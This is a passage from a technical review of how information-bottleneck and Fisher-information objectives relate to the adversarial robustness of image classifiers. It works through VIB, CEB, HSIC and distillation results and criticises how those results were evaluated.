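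The study also involved no attacks, so it is only indirect evidence about adversarial robustness. The fog experiment is better evidence that structure matters as well as frequency, because it showed a large effect even with the average spectrum held fixed.

### Cause, correlate or property of the data

Dependence on high frequencies is not a general cause of adversarial vulnerability. Ordinary networks trained on ImageNet are vulnerable mainly at low and middle frequencies, and the vision-language model was about equally vulnerable in both bands. In experiments by Shao and colleagues, a strong shift toward low frequencies improved robustness only slightly, if at all. Dependence on high frequencies could still contribute to vulnerability in some networks, particularly convolutional ones trained on CIFAR-10, where fine detail carries more of the information about the label.

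Frequency is better supported as a correlate of robustness, provided that the claim names the dataset and the architecture. Several groups, using different methods, have found that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 shifts a convolutional network's sensitivity from high frequencies to low ones. The variance argument can explain this shift when weak, fine patterns help predict the label. If the predictive patterns are already mostly coarse, there is little sensitivity to shift, and robustness has to come from how the network responds to those patterns. The power spectrum of the images does not determine that response.

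## Compression and the information bottleneck

Spectral accounts identify robust features by their variance, smoothness or frequency. Another approach measures only how much information a feature carries. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 values of 8 bits each, or 24,576 bits, while one of ten equally common labels carries log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, so nearly everything in the picture is surplus for classification. An attacker needs a pattern that the network responds to and people overlook, and the surplus is an obvious place to look for one. A network that discarded the surplus would therefore seem to leave the attacker little to exploit.

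### The objective and its variational form

The information bottleneck, which Tishby and colleagues proposed in 1999, turns this idea into a quantity to maximise. For an input X, a label Y and a representation T that the network computes from X with some randomness, it is

I(T; Y) − β I(T; X)

The first term is the information that T contains about the label. The second subtracts β for every bit that T contains about the input.

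Nobody can compute either term exactly for photographs. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, replaced each with a bound that a network can compute, and called the method VIB. The first term is

I(T; Y) = H(Y) + E[ log p(y | t) ]

where p(y | t) is the true probability of the label given the representation. This is unknown, so a second network, the decoder, supplies an estimate q(y | t). The average of log p(y | t) exceeds that of log q(y | t) by a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is never negative. Hence

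I(T; Y) ≥ H(Y) + E[ log q(y | t) ]

H(Y) does not depend on the network, so training can ignore it. The second term is

I(T; X) = E[ log p(t | x) / p(t) ]

Here the network defines p(t | x), but p(t) is an average over all possible images. Alemi and colleagues replaced it with a fixed distribution r(t), the standard normal. By the same argument about KL divergences, this can only raise the value:

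I(T; X) ≤ E[ log p(t | x) / r(t) ]

Combining the two bounds gives the loss that VIB minimises:

E[ −log q(y | t) ] + β E[ KL( p(t | x) ‖ r(t) ) ]

The first part is the ordinary classification loss, computed on a noisy representation. For the second, the encoder gives each coordinate of T a mean μ and a standard deviation σ that depend on the image, and the cost of that coordinate in nats is

½ ( μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ² )

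With μ = 2 and σ = 0.1, the KL penalty is 3.8 nats. Raising σ to 1 lowers it to 2 nats, and a coordinate with μ = 0 and σ = 1 has no penalty but carries no information. Training therefore adds noise where it does little harm to classification. A perturbation that shifts μ by 0.05 moves it half a standard deviation when σ is 0.1, but only a twentieth when σ is 1. This is roughly why Alemi and colleagues expected small perturbations to have difficulty passing through the bottleneck. However, nothing in the loss limits how far a small change to the image can shift μ.

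### The conditional entropy bottleneck

Because T depends on the label only through the image, the information it keeps splits into two parts:

I(T; X) = I(T; Y) + I(T; X | Y)

The first part is useful for classification, and the second is what T reveals about the image beyond its label. VIB charges for both. The conditional entropy bottleneck (CEB), as Fischer and Alemi (2020), in *CEB Improves Model Robustness*, describe it, charges only for the second:

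I(T; Y) − e^(−ρ) I(T; X | Y)

A lower ρ means stronger compression. With exact mutual information, this is the original objective with a different weight, since a β of 0.1 corresponds to an e^(−ρ) of 1/9. The practical difference lies in the bound. CEB replaces the single distribution r(t) with one for each class, q(t | y), whose mean μ_y the network learns. If the encoder outputs f(x) plus noise of variance 1, the average penalty for an image is

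½ ‖f(x) − μ_y‖²

Suppose a one-dimensional encoder maps every image in one of two equally common classes to 3 and every image in the other to −3, then adds noise of variance 1. T then carries at most one bit of information about the image, all of it about the label. VIB's penalty is still 4.5 nats, or 6.5 bits, because its reference distribution is centred on zero, whereas CEB's penalty is zero. CEB can therefore compress the images within each class without pulling the classes together.

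*The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck* (2020) motivates compression with the hypothesis that networks fail on perturbed and unfamiliar inputs partly because they retain too much information about their training data.

### The robustness first claimed

Alemi and colleagues tested VIB on MNIST against FGSM and an attack by Carlini and Wagner that searches for the smallest successful ℓ₂ perturbation. Under FGSM, an ordinary network's accuracy was about 5% at ε = 0.35 and 1% at ε = 0.5, and VIB networks were several times as accurate. The Carlini–Wagner attack reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to 0%, while VIB networks stayed well above that for a broad range of β.

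Some of that advantage remained even when β was close to zero, so compression had almost no weight in the loss. Alemi and colleagues suggested that their combination of encoder and decoder acts like a quadratic classifier, which can be more robust than a linear one. If so, part of the improvement did not come from discarding information.

"Deep Variational Information Bottleneck" reports results for an ImageNet classifier trained with a variational information bottleneck (VIB) on features from an existing network. The classifier reached 80.12% standard accuracy while keeping only about 45 bits per image. With β = 0, which removes the penalty on retained information, it kept more than 10,000 bits and reached 78.87%. An attack intended to make the network classify each of 30 images as a soccer ball succeeded on 17, whereas it always succeeded against networks without VIB. However, it also changed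 the labels of the other 13 images, to classes other than "soccer ball". The VIB network therefore had zero robust accuracy on these images by the usual definition, although the perturbations had to be much larger (their average ℓ₂ length was 43.27, against 6.45 for a comparable network without VIB).

Fischer and Alemi made bolder claims for CEB. They trained wide networks on CIFAR-10 without adversarial examples and tested them with 20 steps of PGD at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. Many were more accurate under this attack than the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, and their standard accuracies were between 93.9% and 95.1%, compared with 87.3% for that network. Robustness tended to rise as ρ fell. On ImageNet, a CEB version of a 152-layer network kept 17.09% accuracy under targeted PGD with a limit of 16/255, compared with 0.09% for the ordinary version.

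Two details of the CIFAR-10 results deserved more suspicion. Fischer and Alemi removed batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales a network's activations. CEB networks that kept it rarely exceeded 10% accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack. If compression removes what an attacker exploits, it is unclear why a rescaling layer should matter so much. Their undefended network also reached 66% accuracy under an ℓ₂ attack, against 45.7% for the adversarially trained one. The attack may have worked badly on the undefended network, but they concluded that adversarial training had failed to generalise to a new norm.

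### Stronger attacks on the same methods

*A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models* (Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues, 2021) tested whether gradient obfuscation had inflated these results. Alexander Alemi, who had helped develop both methods, was a co-author.

They first reproduced VIB's large gains over an ordinary network under FGSM on MNIST. At ε = 0.5, however, these gains could not reflect true robustness. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so an attacker who can change each by 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey. A classifier has to give all these grey images the same label, which is right for only about one digit in ten. The VIB networks scored well above 10%, so FGSM must have missed adversarial examples.

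They then used PGD to attack VIB networks trained at β = 0.01, the setting that had done best under FGSM. With ε = 0.2, 40 steps of size 0.01 and random restarts, robust accuracy fell to zero as the number of restarts grew. At ε = 0.1, the VIB networks looked less robust than the ordinary ones after repeated restarts.

On CIFAR-10, Korshunova and colleagues trained ten CEB networks at each setting, along with ordinary networks of the same design. They excluded the runs in which training collapsed, and the rest had standard accuracies above 90%. Under 20 steps of PGD from one starting point, even some of the ordinary networks scored above the 45.8% of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network. A serious test should not rank an undefended network above an adversarially trained one.

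They then combined three stronger attacks. Two were versions of PGD from AutoAttack, each with 100 steps and five restarts. The third was MultiTargeted, which tries the wrong classes in turn, with 200 steps and ten restarts. The combined attacks reduced the ordinary networks' accuracy to 0%. The CEB networks' accuracy varied widely with the random seed that set their initial weights, and the best network kept 15.8%.

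Plots of the loss around test images help explain the earlier scores. For that best network, the loss was almost flat across much of the allowed region, so its gradient gave PGD little guidance. The three stronger attacks also follow gradients, so even 15.8% may be too high. Korshunova and colleagues thought imperfect attacks might have caused some of the variation between seeds.

Korshunova and colleagues used smaller networks and simpler data augmentation than Fischer and Alemi, so the 15.8% does not directly replace the original figures. But it removes most of the reason to believe those figures, because the original CIFAR-10 test used the kind of attack that had also failed against undefended networks. Korshunova and colleagues concluded that a bottleneck alone is not a strong defence, and left open whether it gives a small real benefit.

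### Two features and one bit

Even without misleading gradients, VIB can fail to find a robust feature. Korshunova and colleagues constructed a problem with a label y of 1 or −1 and two inputs. When y = 1, x₁ is uniform between 0 and 10, and x₂ is uniform between 0 and 1 with probability 0.9 and between −1 and 0 otherwise. When y = −1, the signs of both inputs are reversed. The sign of x₁ therefore always matches the label, and the sign of x₂ matches it 90% of the time.

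The exact bottleneck objective gives the right answer here:

| Information kept in T | I(T; Y) | I(T; X) | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of x₁ | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 − β |
| Sign of x₂ | 0.53 bits | 1 bit | 0.53 − β |
| Both signs | 1 bit | 1.47 bits | 1 − 1.47β |

Keeping only the sign of x₁ is best for any β between 0 and 1. It is also the robust choice, because an attacker who shifts x₂ by 1 toward the wrong class can always give x₂ the wrong sign but cannot affect x₁.

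When Korshunova and colleagues trained a VIB classifier on this problem, it also used x₂, and the shift in x₂ lowered its accuracy. The drop can be large. For example, a classifier that checks the sign of x₁ + 5x₂ is right 97.5% of the time without an attack and 70% under one. Korshunova and colleagues could not identify the cause, but suggested that the approximate objective, its competing terms or the training algorithm might be responsible. The noise that VIB adds may also contribute. If the encoder's output changes gradually with x₁, noise hides the sign of x₁ when x₁ is near zero, and x₂ then helps to predict the label.

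In other problems, even the exact objective favours the fragile feature. Korshunova and colleagues also tested VIB on Tsipras and colleagues' problem, using 100 weak features with mean 0.3y. They expected compression to make VIB rely on the strong feature, which matches the label 95% of the time. But the strong feature's sign carries 0.71 bits about the label, while the sign of the weak features' average carries 0.985 bits, and either sign takes one bit to store. A network with room for one bit should therefore keep the sign of the average, which an attacker can reverse. The trained VIB classifier appeared more robust than an ordinary one, but only when the evaluation included random noise.

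### Why mutual information cannot tell which changes are small

Alemi and colleagues noted in passing that invertible changes to a variable do not alter mutual information. This invariance is convenient in a measure of information but awkward for a theory of robustness. Suppose an image records two independent yes-or-no facts, one as a difference of 100 colour steps and the other as a difference of 2. An attacker limited to 8 steps can disguise only the second. An invertible rescaling can change the first difference to 2 steps and the second to 100. Every representation then keeps the same I(T; Y) and I(T; X), but the attacker can now disguise only the first fact. If both facts predict the label equally well, no rule based on these two quantities alone can choose the robust fact in both cases.

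The bottleneck objective does not include the norm or ε. As Korshunova and colleagues observe, it places no direct penalty on errors within the allowed region, so training can put the decision boundary close to the images. Both of its terms are also averages over natural images only. Attacked images almost never occur naturally, so a network could behave very differently on them without noticeably changing either term.

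A real encoder cannot compute every function, and a network's design may make large, coarse patterns easier to transmit through a noisy layer than faint ones. Any robustness from compression would then depend on this tendency as well as on the number of bits. The limit on the number of bits also applies only while the noise is present, and Fischer and Alemi removed the noise at test time and used f(x) itself. Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, cite earlier work showing that I(T; X) is constant or infinite in a deterministic network, so training cannot compress in this sense. They propose a penalty based on what input features reveal only in combination, and report that it tracks vulnerability to attack where the standard term does not.

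### A bottleneck that measures distance

The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) is another measure of dependence, and unlike mutual information it can take distance into account. It starts from a table K_X of similarities between the images in a batch, which commonly fall from 1 toward 0 as the images get farther apart. A second table, K_T, does the same for their representations. For a batch of n images, the estimate is

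HSIC(X, T) = tr( K_X H K_T H ) / (n − 1)²

where H subtracts averages and tr adds up the diagonal entries. For two images with similarity a as inputs and b as representations, this comes to (1 − a)(1 − b). Stretching one input direction would usually change a, so the invariance objection does not apply in full. But the factor 1 − a is close to zero for nearly identical images. The penalty therefore acts mainly on images that are far apart, whereas an attacker compares an image with a near copy.

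Wang, Jian and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Hilbert-Schmidt Information Bottleneck for Adversarial Robustness*, added the measure to an ordinary or adversarial training loss L, with a sum over the network's layers:

L + λₓ Σ HSIC(X, Tⱼ) − λᵧ Σ HSIC(Y, Tⱼ)

One theorem shows that a low HSIC(X, T) limits the average change that a small perturbation causes in the output. As stated, the theorem assumes normally distributed, independent pixels and averages over images for a fixed perturbation. A real attacker chooses a different perturbation for each image, so the theorem gives little assurance about robust accuracy.

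The bottleneck's own effect is clearest without adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, it raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255 from 8.57% to 34.85%, with almost no change in standard accuracy. On MNIST, under 40-step PGD at ε = 0.3, it raised accuracy only from 0% to 8.33%, still below chance. Wang and colleagues also ran AutoAttack on the CIFAR-10 networks and found their method better than VIB and other bottlenecks, but they call the gain without adversarial training modest. The 34.85% result calls for the same caution as the early CEB results, especially because the attack still left the undefended network with 8.57% accuracy.

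The measured dependence does not fit the compression account well either. In the last hidden layer of the CIFAR-10 network, HSIC(X, T) was 3.45 after ordinary training and 6.07 with the bottleneck, so the apparently more robust network depended more on its input. HSIC(Y, T) also rose, from 4.76 to 8.30. On MNIST, however, dependence on the input fell from 45.29 to 15.68.

The next table gives accuracy under AutoAttack before and after adding the bottleneck to three kinds of adversarial training. MART is a variant that gives more weight to images the network misclassifies. The perturbation limit was 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for the other datasets.

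| Training method | MNIST | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, wide network | CIFAR-100, wide network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 86.62%, 91.57% | 43.42%, 44.46% | 47.25%, 47.60% | 20.91%, 21.61% |
| TRADES | 89.66%, 89.99% | 49.38%, 49.43% | 52.71%, 53.53% | 26.91%, 27.46% |
| MART | 88.36%, 89.99% | 47.97%, 48.21% | 45.48%, 46.99% | 25.09%, 25.21% |

On colour images, the bottleneck adds between 0.05 and 1.51 points, and adversarial training accounts for the rest. The gains are averages over five runs and consistently positive, so there may well be a small benefit, but the evaluation has an error of similar size. The ResNet-18 trained with PGD had 41.17% accuracy under a PGD attack with the Carlini–Wagner loss and 43.42% under AutoAttack. If both attacks used the same images and perturbation limit, AutoAttack missed adversarial examples for more than 2% of the images, about twice the bottleneck's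 gain for that model.

### Bottlenecks combined with a robust teacher

In 2023, Kuang and colleagues proposed information bottleneck distillation, which trains a small network (the student) to imitate a larger, adversarially trained one (the teacher). Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation*, reproduced the method and extended it. In the form they give, the loss has three parts:

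- the difference between the student's predictions on natural images and the teacher's, with weight 0.1
- the same difference on attacked images, with weight 0.9
- the squared differences between the student's and the teacher's hidden features on attacked images, with weight 0.8

The method uses the first two parts as a proxy for I(T; Y) and the third as a proxy for the compression term. The third part resembles CEB's penalty, except that it pulls an image's features toward the teacher's features for the same image instead of toward a class average. It transfers robust features but does not clearly compress anything, because a student that copied its teacher perfectly would incur no penalty and still keep all the information about the image that the teacher keeps.

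Takahashi and colleagues added a second teacher, trained only on natural images. In their first version, this teacher supplies the target predictions for natural images. In the second, called joint distillation, the student also imitates this teacher's hidden features. They tested the networks with FGSM, PGD, the Carlini–Wagner loss and AutoAttack. The table shows results for ResNet-18 students and comparable methods, including RSLAD, which also uses a robust teacher but no bottleneck.

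| Method | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, standard | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 83.40% | 47.76% | 56.21% | 25.48% |
| TRADES | 83.51% | 49.75% | 57.37% | 24.94% |
| Hilbert–Schmidt bottleneck | 85.07% | 49.75% | 59.09% | 25.25% |
| RSLAD | 83.40% | 51.49% | 58.05% | 28.39% |
| Bottleneck distillation | 83.62% | 51.78% | 58.28% | 29.04% |
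| Joint distillation | 84.02% | 51.89% | 59.45% | 28.79% |

Bottleneck distillation is about four points more robust than plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10, but RSLAD achieves nearly all of that gain without a bottleneck. The bottleneck can account for at most 0.29 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.65 on CIFAR-100, and other differences between the two methods could explain those gains instead. The second teacher raises robust accuracy by 0.11 points on CIFAR-10, or 11 test images in 10,000, and lowers it by 0.25 points on CIFAR-100. It improves standard accuracy more clearly.

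When Takahashi and colleagues also removed the module that decides which teacher layers each student layer should imitate, the original method's accuracy under AutoAttack went from 51.81% to 51.93%. They do not make clear whether the feature matching stayed in place, so the comparison does not isolate the supposed compression term. All these students trained on PGD images, so the results cannot show whether a bottleneck gives robustness by itself.

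In *Robust Representation Learning for Spiking Neural Networks based on Conditional Information Bottleneck*, Zha, Fan and colleagues (2026) apply a penalty like CEB's to networks whose units communicate in discrete pulses, and report better accuracy under attack without adversarial training. These networks have no ordinary gradients, so attackers have to use smooth approximations. An attack can easily fail just because of the approximation, so it is particularly important to use many restarts, as Korshunova and colleagues did, and to add attacks that need no gradients.

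### Whether adversarial training compresses

Even if compression does not reliably produce robustness, robust training might produce compression. *Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability* (Terzi, Achille and colleagues, 2020) begins with a result that seems to rule this out. If one adjusts random noise until its features in a robust network match those of a photograph, the resulting image usually resembles the photograph, even if the network never trained on pictures of that kind. The features must therefore retain much information about the image that is unrelated to its label.

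Terzi and colleagues resolve the conflict by changing what counts as information. They add random noise to the network's weights, with more noise on the weights that matter least to the loss, and count only the information about the image that survives in the features, which they call effective information. Under some approximations, it decreases as the Fisher information decreases. Fisher information measures how sensitive the features are to the input, and adversarial training limits that sensitivity in the most sensitive direction. The argument is looser than the paper's title suggests, because effective information depends on sensitivity in all directions, and reducing it in the most sensitive one does not guarantee that the total falls.

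One study directly measured how much noise the weights of a ResNet-18 could absorb on CIFAR-10, and found that they could absorb more when the perturbations used in training were larger. The researchers interpret this as the weights containing less information about the training data. They did not measure Shannon's mutual information between images and features.

They also tested whether robust features remain useful for other tasks. They took ResNet-50 networks trained on one dataset, kept the features almost entirely fixed, and trained a new linear classifier on another dataset.

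| First dataset | New dataset | Accuracy with robust features | Accuracy with ordinary features |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 44.92% | 35.76% |
| CIFAR-10 | MNIST | 88.11% | 64.17% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 74.47% | 80.18% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 70.61% | 55.60% |
| ImageNet | SVHN | 76.90% | 50.46% |
| ImageNet | Dog breeds | 66.25% | 88.39% |

Robust features tended to transfer better than ordinary ones when the new images looked very different from the training images, and worse when they looked similar. A representation that kept only what its first task required should have done badly when moved from CIFAR-100's photographs of animals and objects to the house numbers in SVHN, so robust networks do not seem to be more compressed in Shannon's sense. Their advantage is that a linear classifier can use their features more easily, and it largely disappears with further training.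 When Terzi and colleagues retrained the entire CIFAR-100 network on SVHN, the robust version reached 96.63% accuracy and the ordinary one 96.60%.

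## Penalising sensitivity with Fisher information

The information bottleneck penalises every bit of information a network's representation keeps about an image, whether or not a small perturbation could change that bit. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2019), in *Extracting robust and accurate features via a robust information bottleneck*, proposed penalising the features' sensitivity to changes in the image instead. They measured sensitivity with Fisher information, which statisticians normally use to describe how precisely they can estimate an unknown parameter from data. Here the image is treated as the parameter and the feature as the data.

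### A feature as a noisy measurement

The definition needs a random feature. For each image x, the network computes a value and adds noise, so the feature T has a distribution p(t | x). The Fisher information at x is

Φ(T | X = x) = E[ ‖∇ₓ log p(T | x)‖² ]

where E averages over the noise. The gradient lists how fast the log-probability of the observed value changes as each input value changes. Averaging over images gives Φ(T | X), the sensitivity of the feature.

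For a linear feature T = w · x + noise, with normal noise of variance 1, the log-probability is −½(t − w · x)² plus a constant. Its gradient with respect to x is (t − w · x) w. The bracket is just the noise, whose mean square is 1, so

Φ(T | X) = ‖w‖²

For a single feature with w = (3, 4), Φ is 25, and moving the image by 0.1 along w shifts T by 0.5, or half a standard deviation of the noise. With several such features and independent noise, Φ is the sum of the squared weights, so penalising it is the same as the usual penalty on squared weights.

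Smooth, invertible transformations of T leave Φ unchanged. Dividing T by 100, for example, also divides its noise by 100. Φ therefore avoids the objection of Zhu and colleagues that a function can look more robust merely because it has been scaled down. However, if the noise has standard deviation s, Φ is ‖w‖²/s², which grows without limit as s approaches zero. An ordinary deterministic feature has no finite Fisher information unless it is independent of the image.

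### The two objectives

Pensia and colleagues look for the random feature that minimises one of two quantities:

mmse(Y | T) + β Φ(T | X)

−I(T; Y) + β Φ(T | X)

The first term of the first objective is the smallest mean squared error achievable when predicting Y from T, which suits numerical labels. The second objective measures usefulness by mutual information, which suits class labels. In both, a larger β gives lower sensitivity but worse prediction. Sensitivity is a matter of degree here, whereas Ilyas and colleagues classify features as either robust or non-robust.

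The 2019 version of the second objective also included the bottleneck's compression term, γI(T; X). In their revised version of 2020, Pensia and colleagues dropped it because low Fisher information already limits mutual information. For n input values,

I(T; X) ≤ H(X) − (n/2) ln( 2πe n / (Φ(T | X) + J(X)) )

Here H(X) is the entropy of the images and J(X) is the average squared gradient of their log-density, so neither depends on the feature. The limit exists because someone who sees only T cannot tell neighbouring images apart if T has nearly the same distribution for all of them. If the inputs are 3,072 independent standard normal values and Φ is 1, the limit is about 0.5 nats, and a linear feature with a weight norm of 1 carries 0.35 nats.

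The converse fails, since a single bit can record a fact that an attacker easily disguises.

### Input scale and later layers

Rescaling the input changes the Fisher penalty but not the bottleneck's two terms. The earlier example had two yes-or-no facts, recorded as differences of 100 and 2 colour steps. To separate "yes" from "no" by four standard deviations of the noise, a linear feature needs a weight of 0.04 for the first fact and 2 for the second. The penalties are 0.0016 and 4, and they swap if a rescaling swaps the sizes of the two differences.

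A theory of robustness needs this dependence on scale, because the limit on an attacker's changes is also measured in colour steps. The same dependence makes Φ meaningless until the units of the input are fixed.

The layers after T cannot undo the protection. If a classifier computes its prediction Ŷ from T alone, then

Φ(Ŷ | X) ≤ Φ(T | X)

A later layer with large weights magnifies an attacker's effect on T but magnifies the noise equally. Garg and colleagues' features have no such guarantee.

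The inequality assumes that the classifier sees one noisy draw of T, but Pensia and colleagues average 12 draws in their experiments. Fisher information adds up over independent draws, so their classifier can be up to 12 times as sensitive by this measure. Averaging more draws removes more of the noise, which makes predictions more accurate but gives less protection.

### The two Gaussian clouds again

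Pensia and colleagues tried the first objective on the two-cloud problem of Ilyas and colleagues, in which the most accurate direction relies almost entirely on the narrow second coordinate. For a feature T = w · x + noise, the squared error falls as the following ratio rises:

(w₁ + w₂)² / (2w₁² + 0.2w₂² + 1)

The numerator is the squared distance of each class mean from zero, and the denominator is the variance of T within a class. Capping the weight norm at R caps the Fisher information at R². The best feature uses the whole allowance, and the noise then has the same effect on its direction as an extra variance of 1/R² in each coordinate. The angle θ to the first axis satisfies

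tan θ = (2 + 1/R²) / (0.2 + 1/R²)

A tighter cap makes the two coordinates look more alike, and θ approaches 45°, the direction of the line through the class means. The table also gives the accuracy of a classifier that uses this direction without noise, both unattacked and under an ℓ₂ attack of size 1, and of one that relies on a single noisy draw.

| Cap on the weight norm | Direction | Standard accuracy, no noise | Robust accuracy, no noise | Standard accuracy, one noisy draw |
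|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84° | 99.0% | 58.0% | 99.0% |
| 1 | 68° | 97.4% | 67.3% | 86.0% |
| 0.5 | 55° | 94.1% | 67.0% | 73.8% |

A linear classifier is most robust at 63°, where its robustness is 67.6%, and a cap of 1 recovers nearly all of this. A cap of about 0.77 would give exactly that direction, but the objective does not contain the attacker's limit and cannot identify this cap, so someone has to tune β or R against an attack. The last column suggests that the noise is most useful for choosing the direction during training and is harmful afterwards.

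Pensia and colleagues also solved the problem with a limit on I(T; X) in place of the Fisher penalty. The direction stayed the same however tight they made the limit. (Their printed formula for accuracy under an ℓ₂ attack contains the sum of the absolute weights, which belongs to an ℓ∞ attack. The figures above use the ℓ₂ length.)

### Which directions survive the penalty

For normally distributed data, the solution turns out to be a choice among eigenvectors. Suppose that the inputs and labels are jointly normal, and that the inputs are uncorrelated with the same variance σ². Let Σ be the matrix of covariances between inputs and labels. The eigenvectors uᵢ of ΣΣᵀ are directions in the input, and each eigenvalue λᵢ measures how strongly its direction covaries with the labels. Under the squared-error objective, Pensia and colleagues proved that an optimal set of features is

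Tᵢ = √dᵢ · (uᵢ · X)/σ + noise, where dᵢ = √(λᵢ/β) − 1 if λᵢ ≥ β, and dᵢ = 0 otherwise

No other random feature does better, including nonlinear ones.

The threshold comes from comparing how much a direction reduces the squared error with how much it adds to the penalty. With σ = 1, a direction with squared weight d lowers the squared error by λd/(1 + d) and raises the penalty by βd. Near d = 0, the error falls at rate λ and the penalty rises at rate β, so a direction with λ below β gets no weight. For a stronger direction, the weight grows until the two rates are equal, which happens when λ/(1 + d)² = β.

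The next table shows this calculation for three directions. "Recovered" is d/(1 + d), the share of a direction's possible reduction in squared error that the noisy feature achieves.

| Strength λ | Squared weight, β = 1 | Recovered, β = 1 | Squared weight, β = 0.25 | Recovered, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 50% | 3 | 75% |
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 1 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

With β = 1, only the strongest direction gets any weight, and the features reduce the error by 2 out of a possible 5.25, with a Fisher information of 1. Lowering β to 0.25 gives weight to the second direction as well, which raises the error reduction to 3.5 but also raises the Fisher information to 4. A direction whose strength exactly equals β gets no weight.

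This information-theoretic objective therefore leads to ranking eigen-directions and discarding the weak ones, as the spectral accounts do. However, its matrix includes the labels, so a direction that has no covariance with them has λ = 0 and is always discarded. The graph features of Garg and colleagues need not be related to the labels.

Because the theorem assumes equal variances, it does not show the preference for high-variance directions that the kernel and activation accounts rely on. This preference reappears in the earlier regression example, where the variances are 4 and 0.01. Without a penalty, x₂ gets 20 times the weight of x₁, but if the weight norm of a noisy linear feature cannot exceed 1, the best choice gives x₁ about four times the weight of x₂. The two inputs are equally predictive, but x₂ needs a much larger weight to reach the same signal-to-noise ratio.

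The ordinary bottleneck has thresholds too, like the Fisher penalty. *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (Zaidi, Estella Aguerri and Shamai, 2020) explains that, for normal data, it adds eigen-directions one at a time, at critical values of the trade-off parameter. But their order depends only on how well each direction predicts the labels, and rescaling the input does not change it. In the regression example, the ordinary bottleneck would rank x₁ and x₂ equally.

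### Average sensitivity and the worst direction

An attacker chooses the most damaging direction, while Φ adds up the sensitivity in all of them. For a small perturbation of length ε in the direction of a unit vector u, the KL divergence between the feature's distributions after and before is

(ε²/2) · uᵀF(x)u, plus terms that vanish faster than ε²

F(x) is the Fisher information matrix, the average of the gradient times its own transpose. Its largest eigenvalue measures sensitivity in the worst direction, and Φ(T | X = x) is its trace, the sum of all its eigenvalues. The trace is at least as large as the largest eigenvalue, so a low Φ limits the damage from any small perturbation.

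Pensia and colleagues make the stronger claim that the divergence equals (ε²/2) Φ(T | X = x) for every perturbation direction. That cannot be right in general, because a single linear feature doesn't respond to a perturbation at right angles to its weights. The last step of their proof in the 2019 version establishes only an upper bound, yet the 2020 version still states an equality. Their later results need only the upper bound, so the error has little effect on the mathematics, but it makes the penalty look closer to a worst-case measure than it is.

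For example, ten linear features with orthogonal unit weight vectors have a Φ of 10, and so does a single feature with a weight norm of √10. The penalty treats the two designs as equally robust, although the worst-direction sensitivity is 1 in the first case and 10 in the second.

Pensia and colleagues prove that adding normal noise of small variance δ to every input value lowers the mutual information between input and feature by (δ/2) Φ(T | X). But random noise is a poor model of an attack, because an attacker can choose the worst direction. With 3,072 inputs and one linear feature, the divergence in that direction is 3,072 times its average over random directions.

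The choice of norm also matters, because Φ measures distance in the ℓ₂ norm, and an ℓ∞ attack can shift two features with the same Φ by very different amounts. An attacker with the usual limit of 8/255 can shift a feature with a weight norm of 1 by 0.03 standard deviations of its noise if the weight is all on a single colour value, and by 1.74 if it is spread evenly over all 3,072 values.

In the problem of Tsipras and colleagues, this makes the penalty favour the wrong features. An ℓ₂ attacker needs a perturbation of length 3 to move the mean of the 10,000 weak features to zero, but only length 1 to do the same to the strong feature, so the weak features are collectively more robust in ℓ₂. The best linear feature relies mainly on them even under a light penalty, and a heavier penalty shifts more weight toward them. Without noise at test time, the accuracy of this linear feature under the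 ℓ∞ attack would fall from about 6% to 0.3% as the penalty grew.

### A guarantee for small perturbations

Pensia and colleagues did turn the bound into a statement about labels. Consider a classifier that gives each image the label it would most often receive over many draws of T, and let the margin be the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely labels. For any η > 0, the share of images whose label no ℓ₂ perturbation of size ε can change is at least

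(share with margin above √η) − ε² Φ(T | X)/η − a remainder

The argument is that a small KL divergence allows only a small change in the label probabilities, and that few images can have a sensitivity far above the average. If 95% of images have a margin above 0.5, and ε is 0.5, the second term equals Φ. With Φ = 0.1, the guarantee would cover 85% of images if the remainder were negligible.

The theorem shows that the remainder vanishes faster than ε² as ε shrinks, but doesn't give its value at any particular ε. If a feature is flat near the data and steep a short distance away, the remainder can outweigh all the other terms.

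### How a confident classifier avoids the penalty

A yes-or-no feature shows how easily this can happen. Let T be 1 with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−w · x)) and −1 otherwise. Pensia and colleagues derive

Φ(T | X = x) = ‖w‖² p(1 − p)

The factor p(1 − p) is largest when p is 1/2 and nearly zero when p is close to 0 or 1. The penalty therefore encourages both small weights and confident predictions, as they note. These aims conflict because larger weights make predictions more confident.

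Suppose a single input equals 1 for every member of one class and −1 for every member of the other. With w = 1, the feature is right 73% of the time and its Φ is 0.197. With w = 20, it is almost always right and its Φ is about 0.0000008, so it is far more robust by the Fisher measure. But an attacker who can shift the input by 1.1 can push it across the boundary in both cases, which lowers the chance of a correct answer from 73% to 48% with w = 1, and from nearly 100% to 12% with w = 20.

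Moving the boundary right up to one of the classes need not raise the objective either. If the boundary lies at 0.9 and w is 1,000, a perturbation of 0.11 reverses nearly every decision for the class at 1, but Φ is still practically zero. Both terms of the objective are computed only on naturally occurring inputs, and none of these lie between the classes.

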